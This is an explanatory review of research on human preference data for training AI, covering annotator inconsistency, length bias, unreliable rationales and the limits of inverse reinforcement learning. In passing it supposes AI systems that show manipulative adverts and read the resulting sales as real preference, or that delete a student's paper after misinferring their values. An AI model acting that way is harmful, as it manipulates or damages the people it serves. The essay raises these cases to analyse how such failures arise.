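One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that inconsistent annotators are not paying attention. They answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content and wording of the prompt. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so developers can't screen out inconsistent people in advance. But someone who passes an attention check can still lose concentration later, and the researchers themselves blame careless reading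 for the high scores given to replies that only repeated the prompt. Inattention probably explains some of the extreme cases, though it fits poorly with the kidney experiments, where people took longer over their unusual answers.

Another objection is that a reward model could handle the problem statistically, by allowing some annotators to be noisier than others or some items to be harder. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are possible, but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. They say a developer should discard an answer that carries no information, but can learn from one that depends on the wording if the wording stays fixed. They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction. The first argument is more convincing, because the evidence that errors lean towards leniency comes from the doubtful measure of inconsistency.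 A statistical model could include a category for people who have no opinion, but developers would need to repeat questions to identify them.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many judgements removes random errors but not shared ones, such as annotators reacting the same way to wording. They accept that nobody knows how common these problems are in commercial data, or whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

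### Disagreeing with oneself and with other people

When two annotators pick different responses, they may want different things, or one of them may have given an answer they would not repeat. Studies of consistency often confuse these two causes.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 20 graduate students to compare chatbot answers to 50 questions. Each pair was shown in both orders, but to different students so that they couldn't rely on memory. The verdicts conflicted in 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and in 33.2% of the harder pairs, where one capable model had written all the answers. These figures measure disagreement between people, plus any effect of the order, though Feng and colleagues take them as evidence that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent. The AI models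 in the study each judged both orders, and the best of them, Gemini-2.5-Pro, conflicted with itself in 25% of the harder pairs. This doesn't show that it is more consistent than a person, because no student judged the same pair twice.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students both score responses one at a time and pick between them in pairs. Bansal and colleagues had used a separate group for each method. A student's scores and picks gave the same result 60% of the time, while two different students agreed 54% of the time when scoring and 59% when picking. Students therefore disagreed with themselves across methods about as often as they disagreed with each other using the same method. Most of the mismatches between a student's scores and picks involved a tie, and the two methods produced opposite winners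 in only 12% of cases. The students did not repeat either method, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation from one occasion to the next.

On the most evenly divided pair in the kidney data, 53% of all answers favoured one patient, so two answers from different people would match about half the time. Two answers from the same person would match about 76% of the time. Most people therefore had a real leaning, even though the group was split.

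Boerstler and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they compared statistical models of people's choices. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. But each session's model used at most 60 choices, while each model in the comparison between people used all of that person's sessions. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions of the same participant still agreed only 89% of the time. The models therefore make people look less consistent across sessions than they are.

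Retests would also show why the InstructGPT contractors disagreed in about 27% of comparisons. If each contractor would repeat only about 73% of their choices, they could all have had the same leanings. If each would repeat 95%, two contractors must have leaned in opposite directions in about a quarter of comparisons, and the developer has to decide whose preferences should count. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements, at 50 cents each, would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

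## Do annotators' reasons match their choices?

Retests can show whether an annotator would repeat a choice, but not what the choice depended on. To learn that, a developer might ask annotators what matters to them in general, or why they made a particular choice. PRISM participants answered both questions, and Chen and colleagues compared the answers with the scores that 1,396 of them gave to 29,347 chatbot responses.

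The researchers estimated decision weights from differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one participant scores four responses 80, 60, 50 and 30, and a harsher one scores them 51, 31, 21 and 1. Subtracting each participant's average leaves 25, 5, −5 and −25 in both cases, so harshness can't be mistaken for a preference. The researchers also subtracted the averages from the features of the responses.

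### The largest weight was on length

The researchers used software to measure 12 features of each response. They designed seven of these to match the attributes in the PRISM survey, such as factuality and creativity. The other five, including length and the use of lists, had no counterpart in the survey.

Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer than its rivals, but otherwise similar, scored 5.56 points higher on average (standard error 0.31). Similarity to the prompt had the next largest weight, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings raised scores by 1.93 points, refusals and disclaimers lowered them by 2.14, and words of caution made almost no difference (0.05).

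Even so, these features explain only a small part of the scores. The chatbot that wrote a response and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores among responses to the same prompt. Adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%.

The weight on length was 1.68 points higher when people discussed controversial topics than when they talked about whatever they liked, and it rose with the length of the prompt. Most of the responses were short by today's standards, with a median of 57 words, and about 13% stopped mid-sentence because the chatbots had hit a length limit. Among such short answers, favouring the longer one may be a sensible way to get a full answer, so the result may not carry over to chatbots that can write several pages.

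### Did people reward what they said they valued?

PRISM participants rated most attributes as important, with averages of about 90 out of 100 for helpfulness and factuality. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, meaning how far each rating was above or below that person's average. They tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also gave it more weight when scoring.

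There was little sign of this in the text measures. When a priority was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching measure was only 0.09 points higher (standard error 0.08), so the true difference could easily be zero. Helpfulness was the clearest exception, but that result remained significant after correction for multiple tests in only one version of the analysis.

People may not know what they reward, but the text measures may also have been poor. Participants had rated how well their favourite response did on each attribute, so the researchers could check whether the measures tracked what people perceived. In the table, 0 means no link.

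| Attribute | Text measure | Link with perceived attribute | Feature with the strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | Length (0.09) |
| Fluency | No cut-off or repeated text | 0.09 | The same measure |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | Lists and headings (0.07) |
| Safety | Words of caution | −0.01 | No cut-off or repeated text (0.04) |
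| Creativity | Varied vocabulary | 0.01 | Lists and headings (0.06) |
| Range of viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 | Length (0.09) |
| Fit with values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.02 | Refusals and disclaimers (−0.04) |

Only the measures of fluency and viewpoints were clearly linked to how people perceived those same qualities. People saw longer answers as more factual, but not answers full of numbers and names.

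The researchers therefore measured each attribute in two other ways. The first combined all 12 features, weighted by how well they predicted other participants' perceptions. The second ignored the text and used the average rating of the chatbot that wrote it, such as how factual other participants had found its answers. The link with stated priorities was 0.42 points for the combination and 0.93 for the chatbot averages. People who said they cared about factuality did favour chatbots that other people found factual. When the researchers paired each priority with the averages for a different attribute, the link disappeared (−0.06).

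This is good evidence that stated priorities mean something, although the measures aren't compared on equal terms. A chatbot's average pools many people's ratings, which reduces noise, while each text measure describes a single response. Chatbots that seemed factual also tended to seem helpful and fluent, and when the researchers adjusted for this general impression of quality, the link fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. All these effects are small on a 100-point scale. But a study that finds no match between what people say and what they choose may have measured the wrong thing.

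### True reasons that leave out the cause

The rationales that participants gave on PRISM's sliders closely followed their perceptions of the chosen response. When someone rated the response one standard deviation higher on an attribute, the matching rationale was 0.55 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figure was only about 0.03 for the matching text measure and 0.045 for length. Someone who found a response creative was more likely to cite creativity but hardly more likely to cite anything else, so participants weren't just marking everything high.

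Part of this gap comes from the design. Participants gave the two sets of ratings one after the other, in nearly the same words, whereas most of the text measures poorly captured the attributes they were meant to measure. Some participants may also have concluded that a response was informative because they had picked it.

Even an honest rationale can leave out the cause of a choice. Suppose a participant compares a 40-word answer with a 120-word answer, picks the longer one and says it was more informative. The longer answer may contain more facts, or it may contain the same facts in more words and have seemed informative because it was long. Either way, the participant gives the same rationale, and it truthfully describes how the answer seemed. But if the extra words were padding, a reward model trained on such choices will learn to reward padding, and the developer won't discover this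 by reading the rationales. Similarly, the shoppers in the stocking experiment may really have thought the pair on the right was better made.

Chen and colleagues' data can't show that length creates the impression of factuality, because the longer responses may have contained more information. To find out, researchers would need to vary length while keeping the facts the same. In 2024, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported a similar effect for tone, finding that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

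### Requests for shorter answers

Participants' written comments revealed more about the weight on length than their priorities did. The researchers searched the comments using a set of rules and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter responses and 24% for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher, because although about a quarter of the comments the rules picked out were not real requests, the rules missed about four fifths of the real ones.

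People who asked for brevity gave length less weight in their other conversations. The researchers estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it. That would cancel out the average weight of 5.56, though few people came close to this extreme. When the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, the effect was smaller, at 3.50 points, but still clear. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length.

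Oddly, a participant's request for brevity did not predict their scores in the same conversation. Several comments together may reveal a lasting taste better than a single one does. The comments also covered the whole conversation, whereas the scores covered only the opening responses. Chen and colleagues added this analysis after writing their study plan, so other researchers should repeat it on new data.

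A developer who wants to know how long answers should be is therefore better off asking people about length than asking them to rank factuality against creativity.

### Can a developer learn one person's weights?

People seem to differ in how they weigh length. After the researchers adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 gives longer responses lower scores. The researchers also found lasting differences in how much people minded refusals, liked lists and cared about coherence.

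But they couldn't reliably tell who had which weights. When they split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated weights from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. A typical participant had six conversations, so each half contained only about 11 responses. Even in simulations where people had stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation never averaged above 0.044 for any feature, so the low correlation doesn't show that people lack stable weights.

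People's rationales were much more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the halves. That doesn't make them more accurate, since someone who cites factuality as the reason for every choice will look consistent no matter what caused the choices.

Personal information did little to help predict choices. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding participants' written requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information did better. Stated priorities made no detectable difference, and demographic information made the predictions worse. Switching to a better model that still treated everyone alike added 1.11 points.

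### Justifying a rejected response

PRISM's data can't show whether any particular rationale was false. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by adapting the swapped-photograph experiment to annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. After 10 of the choices, they saw a page with one response, labelled as the one they had selected, and explained why it was better. Four of these 10 pages showed the response they had rejected.

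Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Wu used AI models to work out which response each justification described.

| What the justification described | Trials |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |
| The response originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The response shown in its place | 42 (21%) |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 (35.5%) |

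One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being accurate.

More often, people justified the response they had actually chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. This was true of 69 (62%) of the 111 justifications that described one of the responses. These participants were probably writing from memory and hardly reading the page. Nine people who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so others had noticed but said nothing.

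The sorting is also uncertain. After a second review with three more AI models, Wu moved 13 justifications out of the group that described the swapped text. Two answers to the same question often share content, so the AI models might match a justification from an unswapped trial to the wrong response. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because Wu sorted only the justifications from swapped trials.

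In the experiment, the software recorded each choice before the swap, so the labels were correct. Nobody had to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether the choices were stable. Wu argues that the results undermine the labels used in RLHF, and that participants who notice a swap but stay silent corrupt the data as much as those who miss it. That would be true only if annotation software switched people's answers after they clicked. In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately flipped labels to see how this affects reward models, but that doesn't show how often real labels are wrong.

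The experiment shows that a written justification is poor evidence that a label is right, because most annotators who clicked the wrong button would probably justify that choice too. Wu acknowledges that annotators often don't write justifications in ordinary work, and that professional software often keeps both responses on screen, which should make mistakes easier to spot.

### Finding criteria that nobody stated

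If rationales are unreliable or missing, a developer can try to infer annotators' criteria from their choices. The main obstacle, which the goldfish poems illustrated, is that options usually differ in many ways at once (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, *From Weights to Words*, 2026). Chen and colleagues chose their 12 features in advance, so they could not discover a criterion they hadn't thought of.

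In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and use it to train a model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a method that starts with people's choices and works back to the principles. A language model reads pairs of responses and suggests rules that might explain the choices. The method then merges similar rules, tests them against the data and keeps those that fit best. The paper measures success by how many of the original choices a language model can reproduce by following the rules.

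Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start with the differences between responses instead. They convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They train a small neural network to rebuild these differences from a set of 32 features, using about four for each pair. A language model describes what each feature seems to stand for, based on five pairs in which that feature is strong. They keep the description only if it also fits the feature on other pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a response, allowing for length.

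The researchers applied their method to seven datasets and compared it with inverse constitutional AI on five of them. Of their method's 50 leading features, 43 independently predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 for inverse constitutional AI. Their features were also more specific. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Visitors often preferred unsafe content to a proper refusal.

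A criterion recovered from choices can be misleading too. In a dataset called Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The annotators seem to have been rejecting irrelevant material. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn from these choices to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

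Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues asked a language model to compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features that differed most between each pair of responses. At least one of the four matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the rest, so the annotators were often describing real differences between the responses. This doesn't show that those differences decided their choices, because the researchers selected the features by how much they differed, regardless of whether they predicted people's choices.

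The method also partly solves the problem of short histories, because one well-chosen weight is easier to learn than 12. Annotators disagreed most about formatting. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers learned just this one preference for each person, from up to 16 conversations, and their predictions of that person's other choices improved by only about 1% on a standard measure. When they had few conversations, it helped to pick ones whose responses differed sharply in format.

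### What readers say they like

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' stated priorities with their choices in a matter of pure taste. Sixty readers reported how much and why they read, which genres they enjoyed, and how important they found 12 qualities, such as a gripping plot or an original style. Each reader then chose one extract from each of 100 pairs. The extracts were 150 words long and came from novels, poems and stories, some written by AI. Readers who judged the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance.

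Such differences can reflect a reader's background. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated readers' weights from their judgements alone and sorted the readers into two groups. General readers fell mostly into one group, while another set, which included literature students, was spread across both.

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated priorities are of limited use for predicting choices. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining 10 with 75.8% accuracy, while the best model that used the survey answers reached about 62%.

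The 75.8% is almost certainly too high. The researchers tested each model after each of 10 rounds of training and reported its best result, using the same test pairs every time. With only 10 test pairs, a model that guessed at random in every round would average 74% by this method. The actual inflation is smaller because a model changes only gradually between rounds, but nobody can tell how much of the 75.8% it accounts for.

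A simpler model trained on a reader's own choices predicted about 62% of choices, without the researchers picking its best round. That is no better than the best model that used the survey, but it doesn't prove that survey answers are as informative as choices. The survey model was also trained on everyone's choices, and most of its accuracy may come from tastes that readers share.

In a more direct test from the same study, the researchers gave AI models five of a reader's choices and asked them to predict others. Adding the reader's survey answers and demographic details raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points in the four versions they tried. The survey answers probably contained some useful information, although the demographic details may also have contributed to the gain.

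Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what matters, that 60 readers may be too few, or that people's statements may contradict their choices. The texts were probably also too short for some priorities to have much effect on choices. Someone who loves a surprising plot, for example, can't find one in 150 words. Questions about features visible in a short extract, such as dialogue or imagery, might predict choices better, just as PRISM participants' requests for shorter answers predicted how much weight they gave to length.

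## Can behaviour alone separate values from mistakes?

Someone who picks the longer of two answers may like length, or may want information and mistake length for it. The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a method for inferring what an agent values from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives one reason for doing this. A robot that merely copies an expert driver can fail at a junction the expert never visited, where knowing what the driver cares about would still be useful.

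Even if an agent never makes mistakes, many reward functions explain its behaviour equally well, just as several utility functions can fit the same purchases. Researchers narrow down the possibilities with extra assumptions. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the assumption that some known way of behaving earns an average reward of zero in every situation. But these assumptions are enough only if researchers also know how the agent turns its values into actions.

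People's actions don't always reflect what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student acted rationally would conclude that they wanted to lose sleep and be late. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods allow for mistakes only by extending the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The extended model can represent a student who occasionally misjudges a task, but not one who underestimates every task.

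### The easy goal inference problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a version of the problem with every practical obstacle removed. An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, and considers it wide open.

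A machine with a complete table of what a person would do in every situation could imitate that person perfectly, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, it would need to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn this by predicting the behaviour more accurately. This is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". A simple error model may be good enough for driving, but probably not for designing a city.

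### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy π is what the person does in every situation.
- The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1.
- The planner p is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, mistakes included.

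A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

Suppose an agent always takes A over B. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational agent that values A | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest value |
| An agent that values B and always picks what it values least | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest value |
| An agent with no values that follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Take A, whatever the values are |

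The same construction works for any policy. In the rational explanation, whatever the person does has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0. The theorem makes the stronger claim that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any values.

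More observations don't help separate an agent's values from its mistakes. An observer comparing two explanations should multiply the odds between them by how much better one predicted each new action. Every pair of values and decision process that fits the agent's policy predicts each action equally well, so the odds between these pairs never change. If the agent were known to be perfectly rational, watching it in enough different environments would settle most of the uncertainty about its values. When its rationality is unknown, a new environment only adds more behaviour to explain, and many different pairs can still explain it.

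Even knowing how an agent works may not be enough to separate its values from its mistakes. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine that presses one button until somebody presses a switch, and then presses another. The switch may have overridden the machine's preference, freed it from an obligation or changed its taste. The machine's complete program fits all three descriptions. The distinction matters for software that influences people. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows manipulative adverts and then concludes from the sales that people really like the products.

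Looking at how a person reaches a decision, as well as at what they do, can help separate values from mistakes. For example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her decision procedure would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But an observer could use this evidence only after working out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

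### What a wrong guess could cost

Suppose an assistant has to choose A or B for someone who values their favourite at 1 and the other option at −1. If it gives them A and they wanted B, they lose 2, the most they can lose. If it tosses a coin, they lose 1 on average, whichever they wanted. No strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Researchers call such a loss regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the same limit holds generally. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the worst possible. This limits what an assistant can guarantee, but doesn't mean it would usually do so badly.

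### Does simplicity help?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that it doesn't solve the problem:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit a person also provide a program for the person's policy, after adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. The policy is therefore never much more complicated than an explanation of it.
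2. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, such as "give a value of 1 to whatever the policy does".
3. The three explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation there could be.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation, one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, must be much longer because it has to contain more information than the behaviour does. For example, a policy records how much someone offers for a keyboard after writing down an arbitrary number, but a sensible explanation must also specify how much of the offer was due to that number. People disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them, so the policy doesn't determine these details. If the conjecture is right, the sensible explanation starts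 out far less probable. Each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's starting probability, so 100 extra bits make the odds about 10³⁰ to 1 against it, and no observation will change those odds.

A separate result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of every value, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra instructions. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

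These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. They also depend on what counts as a short instruction. One reviewer of an earlier draft objected that a large allowance for extra instructions would let a vast number of explanations count as "among the simplest" (NIPS's published reviews, 2018). The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and thought it more original than the result about regret. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that penalise slow programs, and argued that the three explanations would still score well.

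Two accounts of someone's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still lead an AI system to treat the person differently. One could raise the same problem for any theory, since invisible angels could be pushing every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. But *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, argues that nobody needs to choose between relativity and the angels, because engineers would build the same things under either theory. A reader's comment shows how preferences differ, using the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and never takes heroin. One system concludes that the coffee is a mistake and helps them cut down. Another reasons that they would want heroin once they had tried it, and concludes that avoiding it is the mistake.

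### Assuming a model of the mistakes

One way to separate values from mistakes is to specify in advance how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two kinds of error, false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind once the $100 is available.

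Evans and colleagues applied their model, which includes temptation, to an imaginary person looking for lunch. In one scene, the person sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. In another, they take a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. A standard model treats the detour as a random slip, but the temptation model can explain it as a way of resisting the donuts. Over three lunches, the person chose donuts twice and the café once. The standard model inferred that they preferred donuts, while the temptation model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café.

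Fifty people judged the same three lunches, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so opinion may be evenly split. Because the person was imaginary, the researchers could compare the model only with other people's opinions, and they acknowledge that the field needs a better standard.

Later work extended this approach. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled agents that alternate between planning and acting, so that an observer can infer their goals even when their plans fail. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that a known bias can even make values easier to infer. If two rewards lie near a dangerous hole, a rational person keeps away from both, so an observer doesn't learn which one they prefer, whereas an over-optimistic person heads for the one they value more.

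But an observer who assumes the wrong bias can get a person's values badly wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that attributes the student's missed deadline to impatience and concludes that the student enjoys writing late into the night. The system might then delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which of an observer's wrong assumptions do little harm. Misjudging how randomly someone acts is one of them. If the person follows the extended Bradley–Terry model but is more or less erratic than the observer assumed, the inferred reward function still ranks every possible policy correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the resulting loss grows at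 most with the square of the error, so halving a small error cuts the maximum loss to a quarter.

Misjudging how someone discounts the future can be much worse. Suppose a person values each day at 0.9 times the day before. To them, gaining 900 today and losing 1,000 tomorrow cancel out, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour whether an action has both effects. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 would value the same combination at −10, which outweighs a real preference worth 1. Larger combinations magnify smaller errors, and Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of errors about what each action leads to, which an observer would make by overlooking the person's false beliefs.

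These are worst cases, and few people may have values with such large cancelling parts. But the weak spots matter in practice, because psychologists have found that people don't discount by a constant factor and often misjudge what will happen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour doesn't fully reveal an agent's beliefs about the world either, so an observer can't simply identify the false ones and correct for them. The output also doesn't show whether the model is wrong. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a method based on the wrong model still produces a well-defined reward function, which need not be the agent's.

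RLHF has the same problem. When people compare clips of an AI system's behaviour, developers typically assume that the people favour the clip in which the system earns more reward. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* proposes that people favour the clip with the better decisions. A robot that wastes a good starting position may still earn more reward than one that makes the best of a bad position. A judge might pick the second robot for its decisions, and a developer who assumed that the judge was comparing total reward would learn the wrong reward function.

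### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases instead of assuming particular ones. They simulated agents moving around small mazes in which some squares were good and others bad. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Half of the agents also made random slips. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer which squares the agents valued. They then measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect using the inferred values.

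| Assumption about the agent | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, with the agent's values known in some mazes | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Fixed planner with random slips | 79.7% |
| Fixed planner with no mistakes | 67.0% |
| Learned planner with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning how the agents planned worked better than assuming it, but only with help, such as starting from near-perfect planning. Without help, the method inferred almost useless values, even though it was the best at predicting what the agents would do in new mazes. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions, against 63.6% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's point that better prediction need not mean a better account of what someone wants.

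Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. When they replaced the network with an exact planner, the values inferred from a perfect agent yielded 98.1% of the available reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. But the exact planner assumed that agents make no mistakes. It averaged only 71.9% across all the agents, and fell to 8.7% for an agent whose only fault was random slips. Exact planning is better when the assumption about mistakes is roughly right, but an observer of real people doesn't know whether it is.

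This help is also harder to provide when the agents are people. Someone can tell the network what some agents valued only if they already know it, and starting from near-perfect planning assumes that people are mostly good at getting what they want. Both versions also assume that an agent makes the same kinds of mistake in every maze. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

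### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The researchers call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a value and what counts as an error. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple assumption can single out a complicated reward function. For example, "People want what they would choose after calm reflection" is a short sentence, but the values it picks out could be very complicated.

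One commenter on Armstrong's post thought the theorem was not much of a problem, because obvious assumptions are easy to find. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and they took this as reason enough to reject the idea that people pick what they value least. Armstrong replied that ruling out a few absurd explanations is easy, but a vast number remain, and ruling out enough of them would amount to writing down a person's values by hand. The sandwich example does support assuming that people aren't trying to harm themselves, but that assumption doesn't show whether daily coffee is a mistake, or whether an annotator who picks longer answers values length.

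The commenter also doubted that there is one true explanation. If a person's brain doesn't consist of a reward function and a planner, no way of dividing their behaviour between the two is correct, though some are more useful than others. An observer would then have to decide what the division is for.

### "That was a mistake"

Asking people whether a choice was a mistake only gives us more behaviour, since speaking is behaviour too. Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say if asked. Suppose an agent always takes A and then says, "That was a mistake, I wanted B." It may want B and keep choosing A by mistake, it may want A and say otherwise out of politeness, or it may have no values and follow one rule for choosing and another for talking. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a policy that includes speech exactly as it does to one that covers only choices.

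An agent's report of what it wanted becomes informative once the observer assumes how often such reports are true. Suppose the observer thinks that the agent is equally likely to want A or B, and that its reports are true 80% of the time. After hearing "I wanted B", the observer should be 80% sure that the agent wants B. If the observer assumes 20% instead, the same report should make them 80% sure that the agent wants A. The agent's behaviour does not show which assumption is right.

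A single figure can't capture how reliable people's reports are, because people thank relatives for presents they dislike and, in the photograph experiments, defended choices they had never made. A realistic assumption would have to specify which reports to trust, such as private ones about something the person could easily notice. The research on self-reports helps with this, but it mostly tested whether people know how they chose. Someone can report accurately that the smell of donuts drew them into the shop, but that doesn't settle whether going in was a mistake.

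Speech is still very useful in practice, because a statement like "I always regret the donuts" covers many choices at once. But the observer has to assume a theory of when people tell the truth about themselves.

### Interpreting someone from scratch

Decades earlier, the philosopher Donald Davidson faced a similar problem when he asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose the speaker says the same word whenever it rains. The word may mean "rain", or it may mean "sunshine" and the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Like the agent that values B and always takes A, the speaker who is always wrong fits the evidence perfectly.

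Davidson answers that interpreters must be charitable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence. Coherence means treating the speaker's beliefs as largely consistent. Correspondence means treating the speaker as responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would, and so as mostly right about them, which rules out interpreting a speaker as always wrong about the weather.

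In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) considers the broader task of working out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given every physical fact about him. Lewis's principle of rationalisation requires Karl's beliefs and desires to make sense of his behaviour. His principle of charity requires them to be those that the interpreter would have in Karl's place, with Karl's history. An interpreter who used only rationalisation would explain every mistake as a strange desire, and would conclude that the student wanted to miss the deadline. With charity alone, the interpreter might treat every unusual taste as a mistake.

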